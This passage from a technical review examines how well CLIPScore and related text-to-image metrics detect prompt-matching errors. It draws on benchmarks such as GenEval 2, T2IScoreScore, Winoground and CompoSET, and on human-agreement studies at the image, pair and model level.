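Ross and colleagues suggest that photographs may score lower because they show richer, more crowded scenes. The caption for a photograph of a dog on a beach might leave out the umbrellas, swimmers and parked cars. A generator given only the caption may draw a dog, sand and the sea. The extra objects in the photograph affect its embedding but not the caption's, so they could lower the cosine without making the caption less accurate. Ross and colleagues did not test this explanation. Crowded scenes may also be difficult for question-answering metrics, since the strongest generator outscored photographs on TIFA as well.

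Developers therefore shouldn't treat the average for photographs as the highest score a generator can reach. A generator can score above it without matching prompts better than photographs do, or score below it and already match its prompts very well. The same effect could hide a tuning gain. If people prefer detailed backgrounds, tuning may add objects that the prompt doesn't mention, and these could lower CLIPScore even as the model gets better at drawing the requested ones.

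### Solved prompts and an outdated judge

GenEval, the automatic check of objects, numbers and colours, has both of these problems. It consists of 553 short prompts. An object detector trained on COCO photographs finds the objects in each image, and the software works out their relative positions from the detector's bounding boxes. CLIP is used only to identify an object's colour, after the software has cropped the image and masked the background. When GenEval came out in 2023, it agreed with human judgments on 83% of images.

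In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval still works for newer generators. They tested eight models on the original prompts and six of them again on longer, rewritten prompts. Three people marked each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total. The annotators answered separate questions about the image's match to the prompt and its quality, which should reduce the halo effect. The table shows the percentage of images judged correct by GenEval and by people.

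| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
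| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the human scores for the two oldest models, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on the original prompts was 17.7 points below the human score. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people rated Gemini highest.

One reason GenEval misjudges images is that newer generators produce images unlike those its detector was trained on. The COCO photographs in its training data usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. In one example, the detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook Bagel's table for a bench. GenEval can also fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much.

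These errors hid how close the best models were to solving the prompts. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images (about 535 of 553), but GenEval's score of 82.1% suggested that far more mistakes were left to fix.

With only about 18 failures left, even a real improvement is hard to detect. Suppose tuning fixed nine of these images and spoiled three others. The human score would rise by 1.1 points, but a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time even if tuning had no real effect. Generating more images for the same prompts would make the estimate more precise, but the score could rise by at most 3.3 points.

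Harder prompts leave more room for scores to rise. On a replacement set from Kamath and colleagues, the best model got only 35.8% of images completely right. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses prompts that people shared on social media after OpenAI released its GPT-4o image generator. For image editing, the relative gap between models was 3.2 times as large on these prompts as on an earlier benchmark. The models differed less at generating images from text alone than at editing.

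Ge and colleagues also argue that the prompts in Pick-a-Pic and similar collections, with their long lists of art keywords, still suit older Stable Diffusion models. Many of the tuning results described earlier come from Pick-a-Pic prompts. If a newer generator's score on these prompts stays flat after tuning, the developer should check whether the base model already got most of them right.

An outdated judge is less of a problem when a developer compares a model with itself. Rewriting the prompts raised both the human score and GenEval's score for all six models, even though GenEval ranked some of the models in the wrong order. FLUX.1-dev gained 22.2 points according to people and 16.7 according to GenEval, Bagel gained 7.4 and 7.3, and Gemini gained 3.6 and 6.7. Much of GenEval's error seems to be specific to each generator and to cancel when that generator is compared with itself. This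 may not hold for preference tuning, which can change a generator's style and make its images harder for the detector to recognise.

The audit's results apply only partly to CLIPScore. The 17.7-point error is not an estimate of CLIPScore's error, because the audit did not separate the detector's errors from CLIP's, and CLIPScore doesn't use a detector, boxes or a pass mark. But CLIP also learned from images that predate today's generators, so its scores could become less accurate in a similar way. Replacing the detector with a vision-language model may not solve the problem, since Kamath and colleagues found that one such metric, VQAScore, agreed less with people on images from generators released after its underlying model.

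CLIPScore may have this problem too. On the photographic prompts in *IMAGINE-E*, people rated FLUX.1 highest of the six generators, but its CLIPScore was the lowest, at 28.49, and the highest was only 30.70. *IMAGINE-E* describes CLIPScore as relatively consistent with human ratings. That is fair for the other five generators, for which the rank correlation is 0.70, but including FLUX.1 reduces it to about zero. One generator can't establish a trend, and the human ratings may reflect more than prompt agreement. Computing CLIPScore for the images in the GenEval audit would be a better test, because people have already marked whether each image matches its prompt and the generators span several years.

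## Whether the scores register errors that are known to be there

When people and a score disagree about an image, either could be wrong, because people may have rated the lighting as well as the match to the prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the score on images with known errors. If a prompt asks for a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear, an image without the bear is wrong however good it looks, and a measure of prompt agreement should score it lower than an image with the bear.

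### Adding errors one at a time

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, built the benchmark T2IScoreScore on this idea. It has 165 prompts and about 2,800 images, with 4 to 76 images per prompt. The images for each prompt form a graph. Those at the top have no errors, and each step down adds a specific error. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, one branch leads to images without fruit and another to images with a blue shirt. Both then lead to images with both errors. The scoring compares images only along these paths, so nobody has to decide whether missing fruit is worse than a wrong shirt.

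Saxon and colleagues made some of the graphs by removing objects and properties from a prompt and generating images from what was left. For others, they sorted stock photographs by content and wrote a prompt for the ones at the top. The remaining graphs contain mistakes that generators such as Stable Diffusion made on their own. Three annotators checked every graph.

The ordering score is the Spearman rank correlation between a metric's scores and the error counts along a path, averaged over all paths and graphs. It is 100 if the metric's ranking matches the error counts exactly, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

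The separation score compares the images at one level of a path with those at the next. Suppose three error-free images have CLIPScores of 31, 33 and 34, and three images with one error have 28, 30 and 32. All the faulty images score 32 or less, but only a third of the error-free ones do, a gap of 67 percentage points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest such gap at any cut-off, here 0.67. The separation score averages this statistic over pairs of neighbouring levels and multiplies it by 100.

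ALIGNScore, in the table below, uses the same formula as CLIPScore with a different encoder. DSG resembles TIFA, but it counts an answer only if the answers it depends on were also right. For example, if the boy isn't in the picture, an answer that his shirt is green doesn't count. GPT-4V and Fuyu are the vision-language models that answered the questions.

| Metric | Ordering, all graphs | Ordering, generators' own mistakes | Separation, all graphs |
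|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 62.6 | 92.8 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |
| DSG with Fuyu | 29.5 | 14.2 | 63.6 |

DSG with GPT-4V needs about a million times as much computing as CLIPScore. It scored eight points higher on ordering, or four points higher on the generators' own mistakes, and lower on separation. Saxon and colleagues conclude that metrics that need little computing, such as CLIPScore, are sufficient, or even preferable, for capturing objective errors, but that conclusion depends on what the two scores measure.

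### What ordering and separation reward

Saxon and colleagues point out a flaw in the ordering score themselves. Suppose four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. A question-answering metric that scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets a perfect correlation. CLIPScore almost never gives two images exactly the same score, so the best it can do is something like 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0, for a correlation of 0.95. In general, the highest correlation that a metric without ties can reach is

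√(1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N³ − N)),

where N is the number of images on the path and t is the number at each error count. In T2IScoreScore, an average of 3.4 images for a prompt share the same error count. Three images at each of three error counts would again give a maximum of 0.95. If that were typical, CLIPScore's 71.4 would be equivalent to about 75.

But ties can also lower the question-answering metrics' correlations. If a metric misses the errors in the two middle images and scores the four images 1, 1, 1 and 0, its correlation falls to 0.82. Such ties are common. *DEPICT* (2026) reports that DSG gave 31% to 41% of items the maximum score on three other benchmarks. It is therefore unclear whether the ordering score puts CLIPScore at a disadvantage overall.

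The separation score has more serious problems. It ignores direction, so a metric that scored every faulty image higher than every correct one would get 100. It is also high by chance when the groups are small. With one image in each group, the separation is always 1 if their scores differ, because any cut-off between the two scores divides the groups completely. With two images in each group and random scores, the separation is 1 in two of the six equally likely orders and 0.5 in the other four, for an average of 0.67.

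Saxon and colleagues give no chance level, so the values below come from a separate calculation. They show the average separation for random scores that, like CLIPScore's, never tie, and for a metric that returns 0 or 1 at random.

| Images in each group | Random scores without ties | Random 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

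The published results fit this pattern. On the generators' own mistakes, DSG with Fuyu had an ordering score of only 14.2 but a separation score of 50.3.

CLIPScore's 90.7 therefore doesn't mean that it detects 91% of errors. If every group had three images, chance would be 57, and CLIPScore would have covered 78% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. DSG with GPT-4V would have covered 77% if it gave only zeros and ones. DSG can give more than two scores, so its true chance level is higher than this assumes, but CLIPScore's lead on separation could still be partly due to the difference in chance levels. Shuffling each metric's scores within each graph and recalculating the separation would give the exact chance levels.

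Another measure in the paper preserves direction by dividing the average drop in score from one level to the next by the SD of all the metric's scores. CLIPScore fell by 0.90 SDs per step and DSG with GPT-4V by 1.10. These values are uncertain, because CLIPScore's overall average is lower than its average for each of the three kinds of graph, which is impossible if all four averages are on the same scale. Together with the ordering score, however, they are good evidence that CLIPScore usually drops when an image gains an error of the kinds in T2IScoreScore.

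### The same words in a different arrangement

Unlike an image with a missing teddy bear, an image that arranges things wrongly can still contain everything the prompt mentions. Winoground tests whether metrics detect this kind of error, using 400 examples that each have two captions with the same words and a picture for each caption. In one example, the first caption describes a dog in a wheelchair beside a person, and the second swaps the dog and the person. A metric passes the image test if each caption scores higher with its own picture than with the other one. Random scores would pass 25% of the time.

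In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) found that ALIGNScore, which did very well on T2IScoreScore, passed the image test only 10.5% of the time. VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the image shows the prompt, passed 57.5% of the time, so the images contain the information needed to pass.

A metric can score below chance even if it doesn't tend to prefer the wrong picture. Suppose the two captions have nearly the same embedding, and one picture scores 31 with both while the other scores 29 with both. The metric then picks the same picture for both captions, so it fails every such example, because passing requires getting both right. Random scores would do better because they sometimes get both right.

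For the same reason, a low pass rate doesn't rule out a small effect that would appear in an average over many images. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) gives a better idea of its size. Each query names two objects and their relation, and is compared with one photograph that fits and 20 that show the same kinds of objects with the positions reversed. One version of CLIP scored the right photograph higher than 51% to 52% of the reversed ones. It ranked that photograph first about 5% of the time, the same as guessing. A method that used the same encoder but located each named object within the image scored the right photograph higher than 81% to 84% of the reversed ones. The encoder evidently holds some information about position that the single cosine doesn't use.

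*ReCLIP* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with simple scenes of coloured shapes, finding that CLIP's scores largely ignore spatial relations.

Other tests change one thing at a time in more natural scenes. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) replaces an object or changes an attribute in everyday photographs, and changes number or position in generated scenes. Human annotators checked the results. CLIP and similar encoders did relatively well on objects and attributes, had trouble with counting, and scored below chance on spatial relations.

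Leiter and colleagues cover more kinds of error, with two sets of tests. In the automatically generated set, they scored images against the original prompt and compared the best-scoring of five images made for that prompt with the best-scoring of five made for an altered one. CLIPScore was higher for the right image 83% of the time when the alteration moved something to an unusual setting, such as a sheep from a field to a city, and 73% of the time when it changed a single property. Some of these failures may have occurred because the generators don't always draw the altered prompt correctly.

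For the other set, an annotator removed every image that didn't show the required property. The 280 pairs of prompts cover eight difficult categories, including counting, body parts and spatial relations. When the image varied, CLIPScore and four other metrics were right at most 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. People were right about 97% of the time. Spatial relations and body parts were the hardest categories overall.

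A lower figure for CLIPScore is harder to interpret. In *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2023) generated images for pairs of sentences that differ mainly in word order. CLIPScore matched both images to their sentences in only 6% of qualifying pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 8% from SDXL. But a generator asked for a cat flying a kite behind a kid may draw the kid flying the kite, which leaves no correct image to match to that sentence. Each metric was also tested on a different set of pairs, because a pair qualified only if that metric gave both images high enough scores.

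### Why training on captions can leave word order out

CLIP can do well in training without learning these distinctions. For each picture, it has to pick the right caption from the 32,768 in the batch. If the picture shows a red tin next to a blue bottle, almost none of the other captions will mention both a tin and a bottle, so an encoder that ignores word order can pick the right one nearly every time.

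A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive is. The training penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives the right caption. If the batch also contains "a blue tin next to a red bottle", and the encoder gives both captions the same cosine, P is at most 0.5 and the penalty is at least 0.69. If only one picture in 10,000 has such a rival in its batch, learning to tell the two captions apart would lower the average penalty by about 0.00007. Improving how the encoder recognises objects, scenes and styles would lower it more.

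This would also explain why colour does better than position in some tests. A caption that mentions a red car is often compared with captions about cars of other colours, or about nothing red, so "red" helps to identify the picture. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which traces the parts of an image that raise CLIP's score for a word, found that the model located objects by colour better than by other attributes and captured shape and material only to a limited extent. But a model can detect red in an image without identifying which object is red.

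If the problem is that the training data lacks close alternatives, adding them should help, and to some extent it does. Awal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 64,000 examples with minimal changes to both image and text, and it improved on a range of tests of fine detail.

### Do newer encoders do better?

Newer encoders have made clear progress on tests that change only the caption. One common test, SugarCrepe, has 7,511 trials, each with one image, a correct caption and a wrong one that adds, replaces or swaps something (*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, 2026). ARO, an earlier benchmark, also keeps the image fixed and alters the caption to test relations, attributes and word order.

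*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports average SugarCrepe scores of 73.0% for CLIP and 85.1% for FSC-CLIP, a version built to handle such captions better. On the image-to-text part of SugarCrepe++, a harder successor, *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) reports averages of 67.9% for FSC-CLIP and 69.8% for its own encoder, READ-CLIP. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) obtained considerable gains on several such benchmarks using only ordinary captions.

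Some of this success may depend little on the image. When SugarCrepe makes a wrong caption by adding an object or attribute, it is nearly always longer than the correct one. *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that an encoder that prefers shorter captions would get almost all of those trials right.

Progress is much less convincing on tests that change the image, the kind that matters for evaluating a generator. BiVLC adds a generated picture for each wrong caption and requires both matching pairs to score higher than both mismatched ones. CLIP passes 36.8% of the time and FSC-CLIP 46.5%, while chance would give about 17%. On BiSCoR-Ctrl, which uses rendered scenes, CLIP passes 1.4% of the time and FSC-CLIP 1.2%, so FSC-CLIP's extra training helped with captions but not with these images.

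*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, October 2026) is the most tightly controlled version of this test. Delisle and Perona started with 80 detailed generated scenes and changed one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin or the number of objects, to make 1,776 pairs. On average, 8% of the pixels change between the two images in a pair, compared with 97% in most earlier two-image benchmarks, where the pictures differ in scene and layout. All 22 encoders tested scored at or below chance. The captions fit within CLIP's 77-token limit, so truncation doesn't explain the failures.

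This result is worse than the one from VisMin, where encoders handled objects and attributes fairly well. The edits in CompoSET often affect a small item in a crowded scene, which changes the image's embedding less than replacing a dog in the middle of a couch does. The pass criteria are also strict, so an encoder that scores one of the two images slightly higher regardless of the caption will fail. CompoSET therefore doesn't show that CLIPScore misses every wrong colour, but it gives little reason to expect that a newer encoder would detect small corrections.

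### Prompts that say what to leave out

Negation poses a related problem, because a prompt for "a non-red cup" still contains the word "red". In *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), 36 annotators answered yes-or-no questions about 600 generated images, such as whether there is a cup and whether it is red. Each image's reference score is the share of requirements it met.

CLIPScore's rank correlation with that reference (Kendall's tau) was 0.39 on prompts with one positive statement and −0.01 on prompts with one negated statement. Each figure comes from only 90 images, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain a drop this large. The correlation for NegationCLIP, an encoder trained on negated captions, fell from 0.29 to 0.03. PickScore's fell from 0.49 to −0.02, so training on human preferences doesn't solve the problem either.

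A real improvement could lower CLIPScore. In 41.5% of the failed statements that Elfatairy and colleagues found across eleven generators, the image showed what the prompt had ruled out. If tuning led a generator to draw a blue cup when the prompt ruled out a red one, the image would no longer match the word "red" and its score might drop.

### Correlations with the wording of the prompt

Ross and colleagues also tested whether metrics are sensitive to text and images, but most of their evidence is about the prompts rather than errors. They correlated the scores with the length, reading difficulty and grammatical complexity of COCO captions. DSG's correlation with length was between −0.94 and −0.74 across image sources, while CLIPScore's was between −0.10 and 0.50. They also correlated the scores with three "visual" properties of the captions: how concrete the words are, how easily they bring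 an image to mind, and how many name ImageNet object classes. CLIPScore's correlations with these were all between −0.12 and 0.12. Ross and colleagues take the difference between the two sets of correlations as a sign that the metrics rely on language more than on images.

The "visual" properties, however, describe the words of the prompt, and no image changes in this test. Suppose a metric measured prompt agreement perfectly, and a generator was equally good at concrete and abstract prompts. The metric's scores would then have zero correlation with concreteness, through no fault of the metric. If the same generator made more mistakes on long prompts, the scores would have a strong negative correlation with length. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that hard prompts may cause errors in the generator, the model that writes the questions or the one that answers them. Their correlations don't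 distinguish between these cases, so they don't show whether a metric detects errors.

Two of their other experiments are more useful. When they used random images, CLIPScore dropped sharply, so it does register a completely wrong picture. When they scrambled the word order instead, CLIPScore changed the least of the four metrics. This fits the idea that CLIP treats a prompt largely as a set of words, although a scrambled sentence is a different kind of error from a badly arranged picture.

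### What a corrected error would add to CLIPScore

These results give a rough estimate of how much correcting errors would raise the average score. In T2IScoreScore, CLIPScore fell by about 0.90 SDs for each error. If single-image scores have an SD of 6 points, as they did for Stable Diffusion 1.5, correcting one error would add about 5.4 points to an image's score. A tuned model that restored a missing object in one image out of ten would gain 0.54 points on average, which an evaluator could detect with about 500 pairs of images.

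Position errors are much harder to detect than missing objects. If the correct arrangement outscores the reversed one 51.2% of the time, the average difference is about 0.03 SDs. If the score changes have an SD of 4.3 points, as they did for SDXL after Diffusion-DPO, correcting a left-right error adds about 0.13 points to an image's score. Correcting one in ten images would raise the average by 0.013 points, which would take more than 800,000 pairs to detect. The estimates for position and missing objects both borrow their SDs from other experiments, but position errors would still be far harder to detect even if those SDs were badly wrong.

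CLIPScore would probably rise if tuning added missing objects or corrected a wrong setting. It might also register a corrected colour if the object fills much of the image and the wrong colour doesn't appear elsewhere in the prompt. It would probably miss the correction of colours swapped between two objects, because the same words fit the image before and after. It would probably also miss corrections to left and right, to who is doing what to whom, and to most errors in number, such as four dogs becoming three.

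For a model tuned with GenEval as the reward, as in Hu and colleagues' work, a rise in CLIPScore could mean that more of the requested objects appear. Even if the score stayed flat, the model might have learned to count the objects and put them in the right places.

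## Agreement with human judgments

Human ratings of ordinary generated images cover whatever people notice, which can include mistakes that the designers of tests with known errors did not think to test. How well CLIPScore agrees with these ratings depends on what researchers compare, and the comparison they make most often is the least relevant to tuning.

### Images, pairs and models

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested metrics at three levels. A metric's scores for single images should rise and fall with human ratings. When people compare two images made for the same prompt, the metric should give the higher score to the one they chose. When whole models are compared, its average score should be higher for the better model.

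A metric can rank every pair of images correctly and still rank the models incorrectly. In an example from Wiles and colleagues, model A is far better than model B on one of three prompts and very slightly worse on the other two, so A is better overall. A metric scores A's images 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and B's images 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. It ranks all three pairs correctly but gives B the higher average, 0.55 to A's 0.1.

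A developer compares the average scores of a tuned model and its base over the same prompts, so a score's agreement with human judgments of whole models matters most. Correlations over single images are the least relevant because they mix images made from different prompts. If CLIPScore gave every picture of a flamingo five points more than an equally good picture of a bus, its correlation with human ratings would fall, but the change from the base model to the tuned one would stay the same. Agreement on pairs of images from the same prompt is more relevant than single-image correlation, since the average gain is the average of the differences within pairs.

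Apart from a few user studies of tuned models, such as DMPO's, the evidence comes from largely unrelated generators.

### Single images

Kasaei and colleagues correlated their 12 metrics with human ratings in eight prompt categories. The values below are Spearman rank correlations. DA Score uses question answering to check each object and its attributes, and HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

| Category | CLIPScore | Best metric |
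|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.73 (ImageReward) |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.44 | 0.54 (HPS) |
| 2D position | 0.37 | 0.53 (VQAScore) |
| 3D position | 0.32 | 0.43 (DSG) |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.52 (ImageReward) |
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.77 (DA Score) |
| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.64 (VQAScore) |
| Number | 0.22 | 0.53 (TIFA) |

CLIPScore's rank ranged from joint fourth, for 2D position, to tenth, for number. When Kasaei and colleagues predicted the human ratings from all 12 metrics together, CLIPScore's weight was zero in four categories, negative in three and positive only for non-spatial relations, such as a man holding a guitar. Individual weights are hard to interpret when the metrics overlap this much, but CLIPScore evidently added little to the other eleven.

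The 0.37 correlation for 2D position is surprising because CLIP barely distinguishes left from right. A likely reason is that the images come from older generators, which often leave out one of the two objects. A missing object lowers both human ratings and CLIPScore, so the two correlate even if CLIPScore ignores position. That correlation would not help CLIPScore detect the improvement when a model that already draws both objects is tuned to place them correctly.

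Wiles and colleagues found lower values. They collected ratings for about 2,000 prompts and four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, and Google's Muse and Imagen. Half the prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers built the other half to test particular skills, such as counting or rendering text. CLIPScore's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.13 to 0.16 on the existing prompts and 0.18 to 0.26 on the new ones.

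The choice of CLIP checkpoint made some difference. On one type of rating for the existing prompts, the usual ViT-B/32 scored 0.14, while a model of the same size trained on a larger public dataset scored 0.21. Much bigger versions scored only slightly higher, and none of the CLIP-like encoders that Wiles and colleagues tried exceeded 0.27 on any set of ratings.

*Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) reports a correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.13 between CLIPScore and experts' ratings of how well pictures matched the simplified sentences they were meant to accompany. The correlation rose to 0.17 after adjusting for how generous each expert was, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for individual experts.

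These averages may overstate how well CLIPScore detects gains from tuning. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) divides a set of rated images into five groups, from badly to well matched, and correlates CLIPScore with the ratings inside each group. The correlation is low among the well-matched images, which would include most output from a recent generator. Some decline is unavoidable because ratings differ less within a narrow group, so noise has a larger effect. But a modified score from the same paper has its low correlations among badly matched images instead, so noise probably does not fully explain the decline.

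CLIPScore did much better in an older comparison. In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) gathered 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images and counted an image as correct if its CLIPScore was above a threshold. This method agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, compared with 83% for GenEval and 88% between annotators. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, CLIPScore matched their judgment 87% of the time and GenEval 91%.

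That 80% is a generous estimate, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the CLIP version that agreed best with their annotators and then set the best threshold for each type of prompt separately. It is also an average over types of prompt with very different results. CLIPScore was slightly ahead of GenEval on single objects and colours but 22 points behind on counting. The prompts were short templates such as "a photo of two dogs", where the most common failure may be a missing object.

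### Two images for one prompt

CLIPScore agrees better with human judgments when it compares two images made for the same prompt. In *Imagen Editor and EditBench*, Wang, Saharia and colleagues (2022) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture according to a prompt. They sampled 10,000 pairs of images with the same prompt and different human scores, rather than using ordinary correlations, because even people find it hard to compare images made for different prompts. CLIPScore was higher for the image with the higher human score in 68% to 76% of the pairs, provided it was computed on the part of the picture that the prompt described.

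In the Gecko study, raters saw two images side by side and chose the one that matched the prompt better. CLIPScore agreed with them 67.2% of the time on the skill-based prompts but only 54.4% on the prompts from existing datasets. Raters could also answer "unsure", but CLIPScore almost never produces a tie, so any "unsure" pairs kept in the calculation lower its agreement rate.

Even people's ratings of single images don't predict the side-by-side choices very well. On prompts that raters judged consistently, Wiles and colleagues found that these ratings predicted the choice about 71% of the time, whichever rating method they used. On the same kind of prompts, CLIPScore was right 67.1% of the time for the skill-based half of the prompt set and 59.7% for the other half. Ties probably lower the human figure, but CLIPScore is much closer to human ratings on pairs than its correlations of 0.13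 to 0.26 would suggest. The difference makes sense if much of CLIPScore's error is an offset shared by all images for a prompt, which cancels when two of them are compared.

### Whole models

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's average score with the human votes it received. One set of votes came from the PartiPrompts Arena, a website where visitors chose between images from four generators.

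| Generator | Human preference rate | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.8% | 32.79 |
| Kandinsky 2 | 46.1% | 32.62 |
| Würstchen | 42.7% | 31.72 |
| Karlo | 29.2% | 33.01 |

They report a correlation of 0.12 for CLIPScore and 0.83 for HPSv2. Their table labels both values as squared correlations, but the scores above give an unsquared correlation of 0.03 for CLIPScore, so the 0.12 seems to be a mistake. The difference matters little in practice because, with four models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.96 to 0.96, almost the full range of possible correlations.

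Koo and colleagues' comparison of nine newer generators is more informative. They scored the generators' images for 1,000 COCO captions and took the human ranking from another voting site. CLIPScore agreed with the human ranking on the order of 17 of the 36 pairs of models, about what guessing would achieve, and its correlation with that ranking was −0.05. FLUX.1-dev, the model people liked best, had the lowest CLIPScore, as FLUX.1 did in *IMAGINE-E*. Without FLUX.1-dev, the correlation rises to 0.25.

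On HPDv2 prompts, the published 0.63 is a squared correlation, and the actual correlation is −0.80. CLIPScore ordered only 7 of the 45 pairs correctly, so taken at face value, it ranked the models almost backwards. But there is reason to doubt the data. The CLIPScores average about 15, half the level in the paper's other two comparisons, and real photographs score only 13.1. Scores that low are typical of images paired with the wrong captions. The human ranking is also surprising. It puts GLIDE above photographs and far above Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas the raters in Otani and colleagues' study preferred Stable Diffusion on both realism and prompt match. This result shouldn't count for much until someone repeats it.

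All these votes measure overall preference, so a metric of prompt agreement need not match them. The Gecko study is a fairer test because its raters judged only how well each image matched its prompt. Their ratings showed a clear winner in five of the six pairs of generators. CLIPScore got three of the five right and reversed the other two, placing SDXL above Muse and Stable Diffusion 1.5 above Imagen. None of the other metrics that Wiles and colleagues tested reversed a pair, though some failed to detect a difference that the raters saw.

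Wang and colleagues found that CLIPScore only partly agreed with human judgments. It correctly ranked their best model, Imagen Editor, first with a score of 31.5. The other three models scored between 29.1 and 29.7. Stable Diffusion came second, although people rated it last on most types of prompt. Wang and colleagues still concluded that CLIPScore was the most useful metric for choosing between versions of a model, because the alternatives they tried did worse.

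### A high correlation can hide a failure on close models

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem years earlier. At the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, the leading metrics reached correlations as high as 0.9 with human scores across all systems. Among only the best four systems, the correlation shrank towards zero or became negative for seven of the 18 language pairs.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, traced part of this to outliers. Almost any metric can recognise a terrible translation system, and a single terrible system can produce a high correlation by itself. Across 22 English-to-German systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, but −0.01 without two outliers. The correlation for BLEU, the standard metric, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

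An outlier can lower a metric's correlation with human judgments. For Gujarati to English, removing one outlier that BLEU had scored inaccurately raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. A low correlation among a few systems of similar quality doesn't prove that a metric is bad. For German to English, BLEU's ranking matched the human ranking of the systems in second to fifth place but reversed that of the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues point out that people may see no real difference between such systems, in which case the correlation is due to chance.

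Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how well automatic scores for text summaries agree with human judgments when only pairs of systems with the small score differences common in practice are compared. For ROUGE, the standard metric, their best estimate of the correlation was near zero.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the true quality of many generators has a standard deviation of 1, and a metric adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 that belongs to the generator, perhaps because of its style. The error stays the same however many prompts the evaluator uses. Across all the generators, the correlation between the metric and true quality is

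1 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 0.89.

The error in the difference between two generators' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71. If their true quality differs by 0.2, the metric ranks the better one higher with probability Φ(0.2 / 0.71), or 61%.

A tuned model and its base, however, may share most of that error. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the error in the difference shrinks to 0.5 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.22, and the chance of a correct ranking rises to 81%. GenEval's misjudgments of individual generators largely cancelled in this way when Kamath and colleagues rewrote its prompts. If tuning changes the style a lot, less of the error cancels. A correlation across unrelated generators, whether high or low, doesn't show how much error cancels between a tuned model and its base, so CLIPScore's poor record in the last section of evidence doesn't prove that it fails on tuned models.

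Wang and colleagues tested CLIPScore on close models that they created artificially. They built each hybrid model by randomly choosing which model's image to use for each prompt, so any two hybrids have the same expected quality and differ only by chance. When CLIPScore was computed on the relevant part of the image, it
agreed with people on the best of four hybrids 39% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the hybrids' average CLIPScores and average human ratings both follow a normal distribution, this is equivalent to picking the better of two hybrids about 61% to 68% of the time.

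This test probably understates how well CLIPScore can detect gains from tuning. As the number of prompts grows, the gap between two hybrids' human scores shrinks as fast as the gap between their CLIPScores, so a larger evaluation doesn't help. But a real improvement from tuning persists with more prompts, while random errors average out.

### How reliable are the raters?

Some human ratings are also poor measurements. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on image generation and found that 20 included a human evaluation, but none of those 20 reported how well the raters agreed. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

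How much raters agree depends on the wording of the question, the choice of workers and the prompts. Otani and colleagues had crowd workers rate how well 200 images matched their captions. With ordinary labels on a five-point scale, agreement between workers (alpha) was 0.07. More specific wording for the question and the answers raised it to 0.26, and recruiting only workers with a record of good performance raised it to 0.44. In the main study, alpha was 0.48 for COCO captions and 0.40 for PartiPrompts, but 0.19 for DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts with rare words and misspellings.

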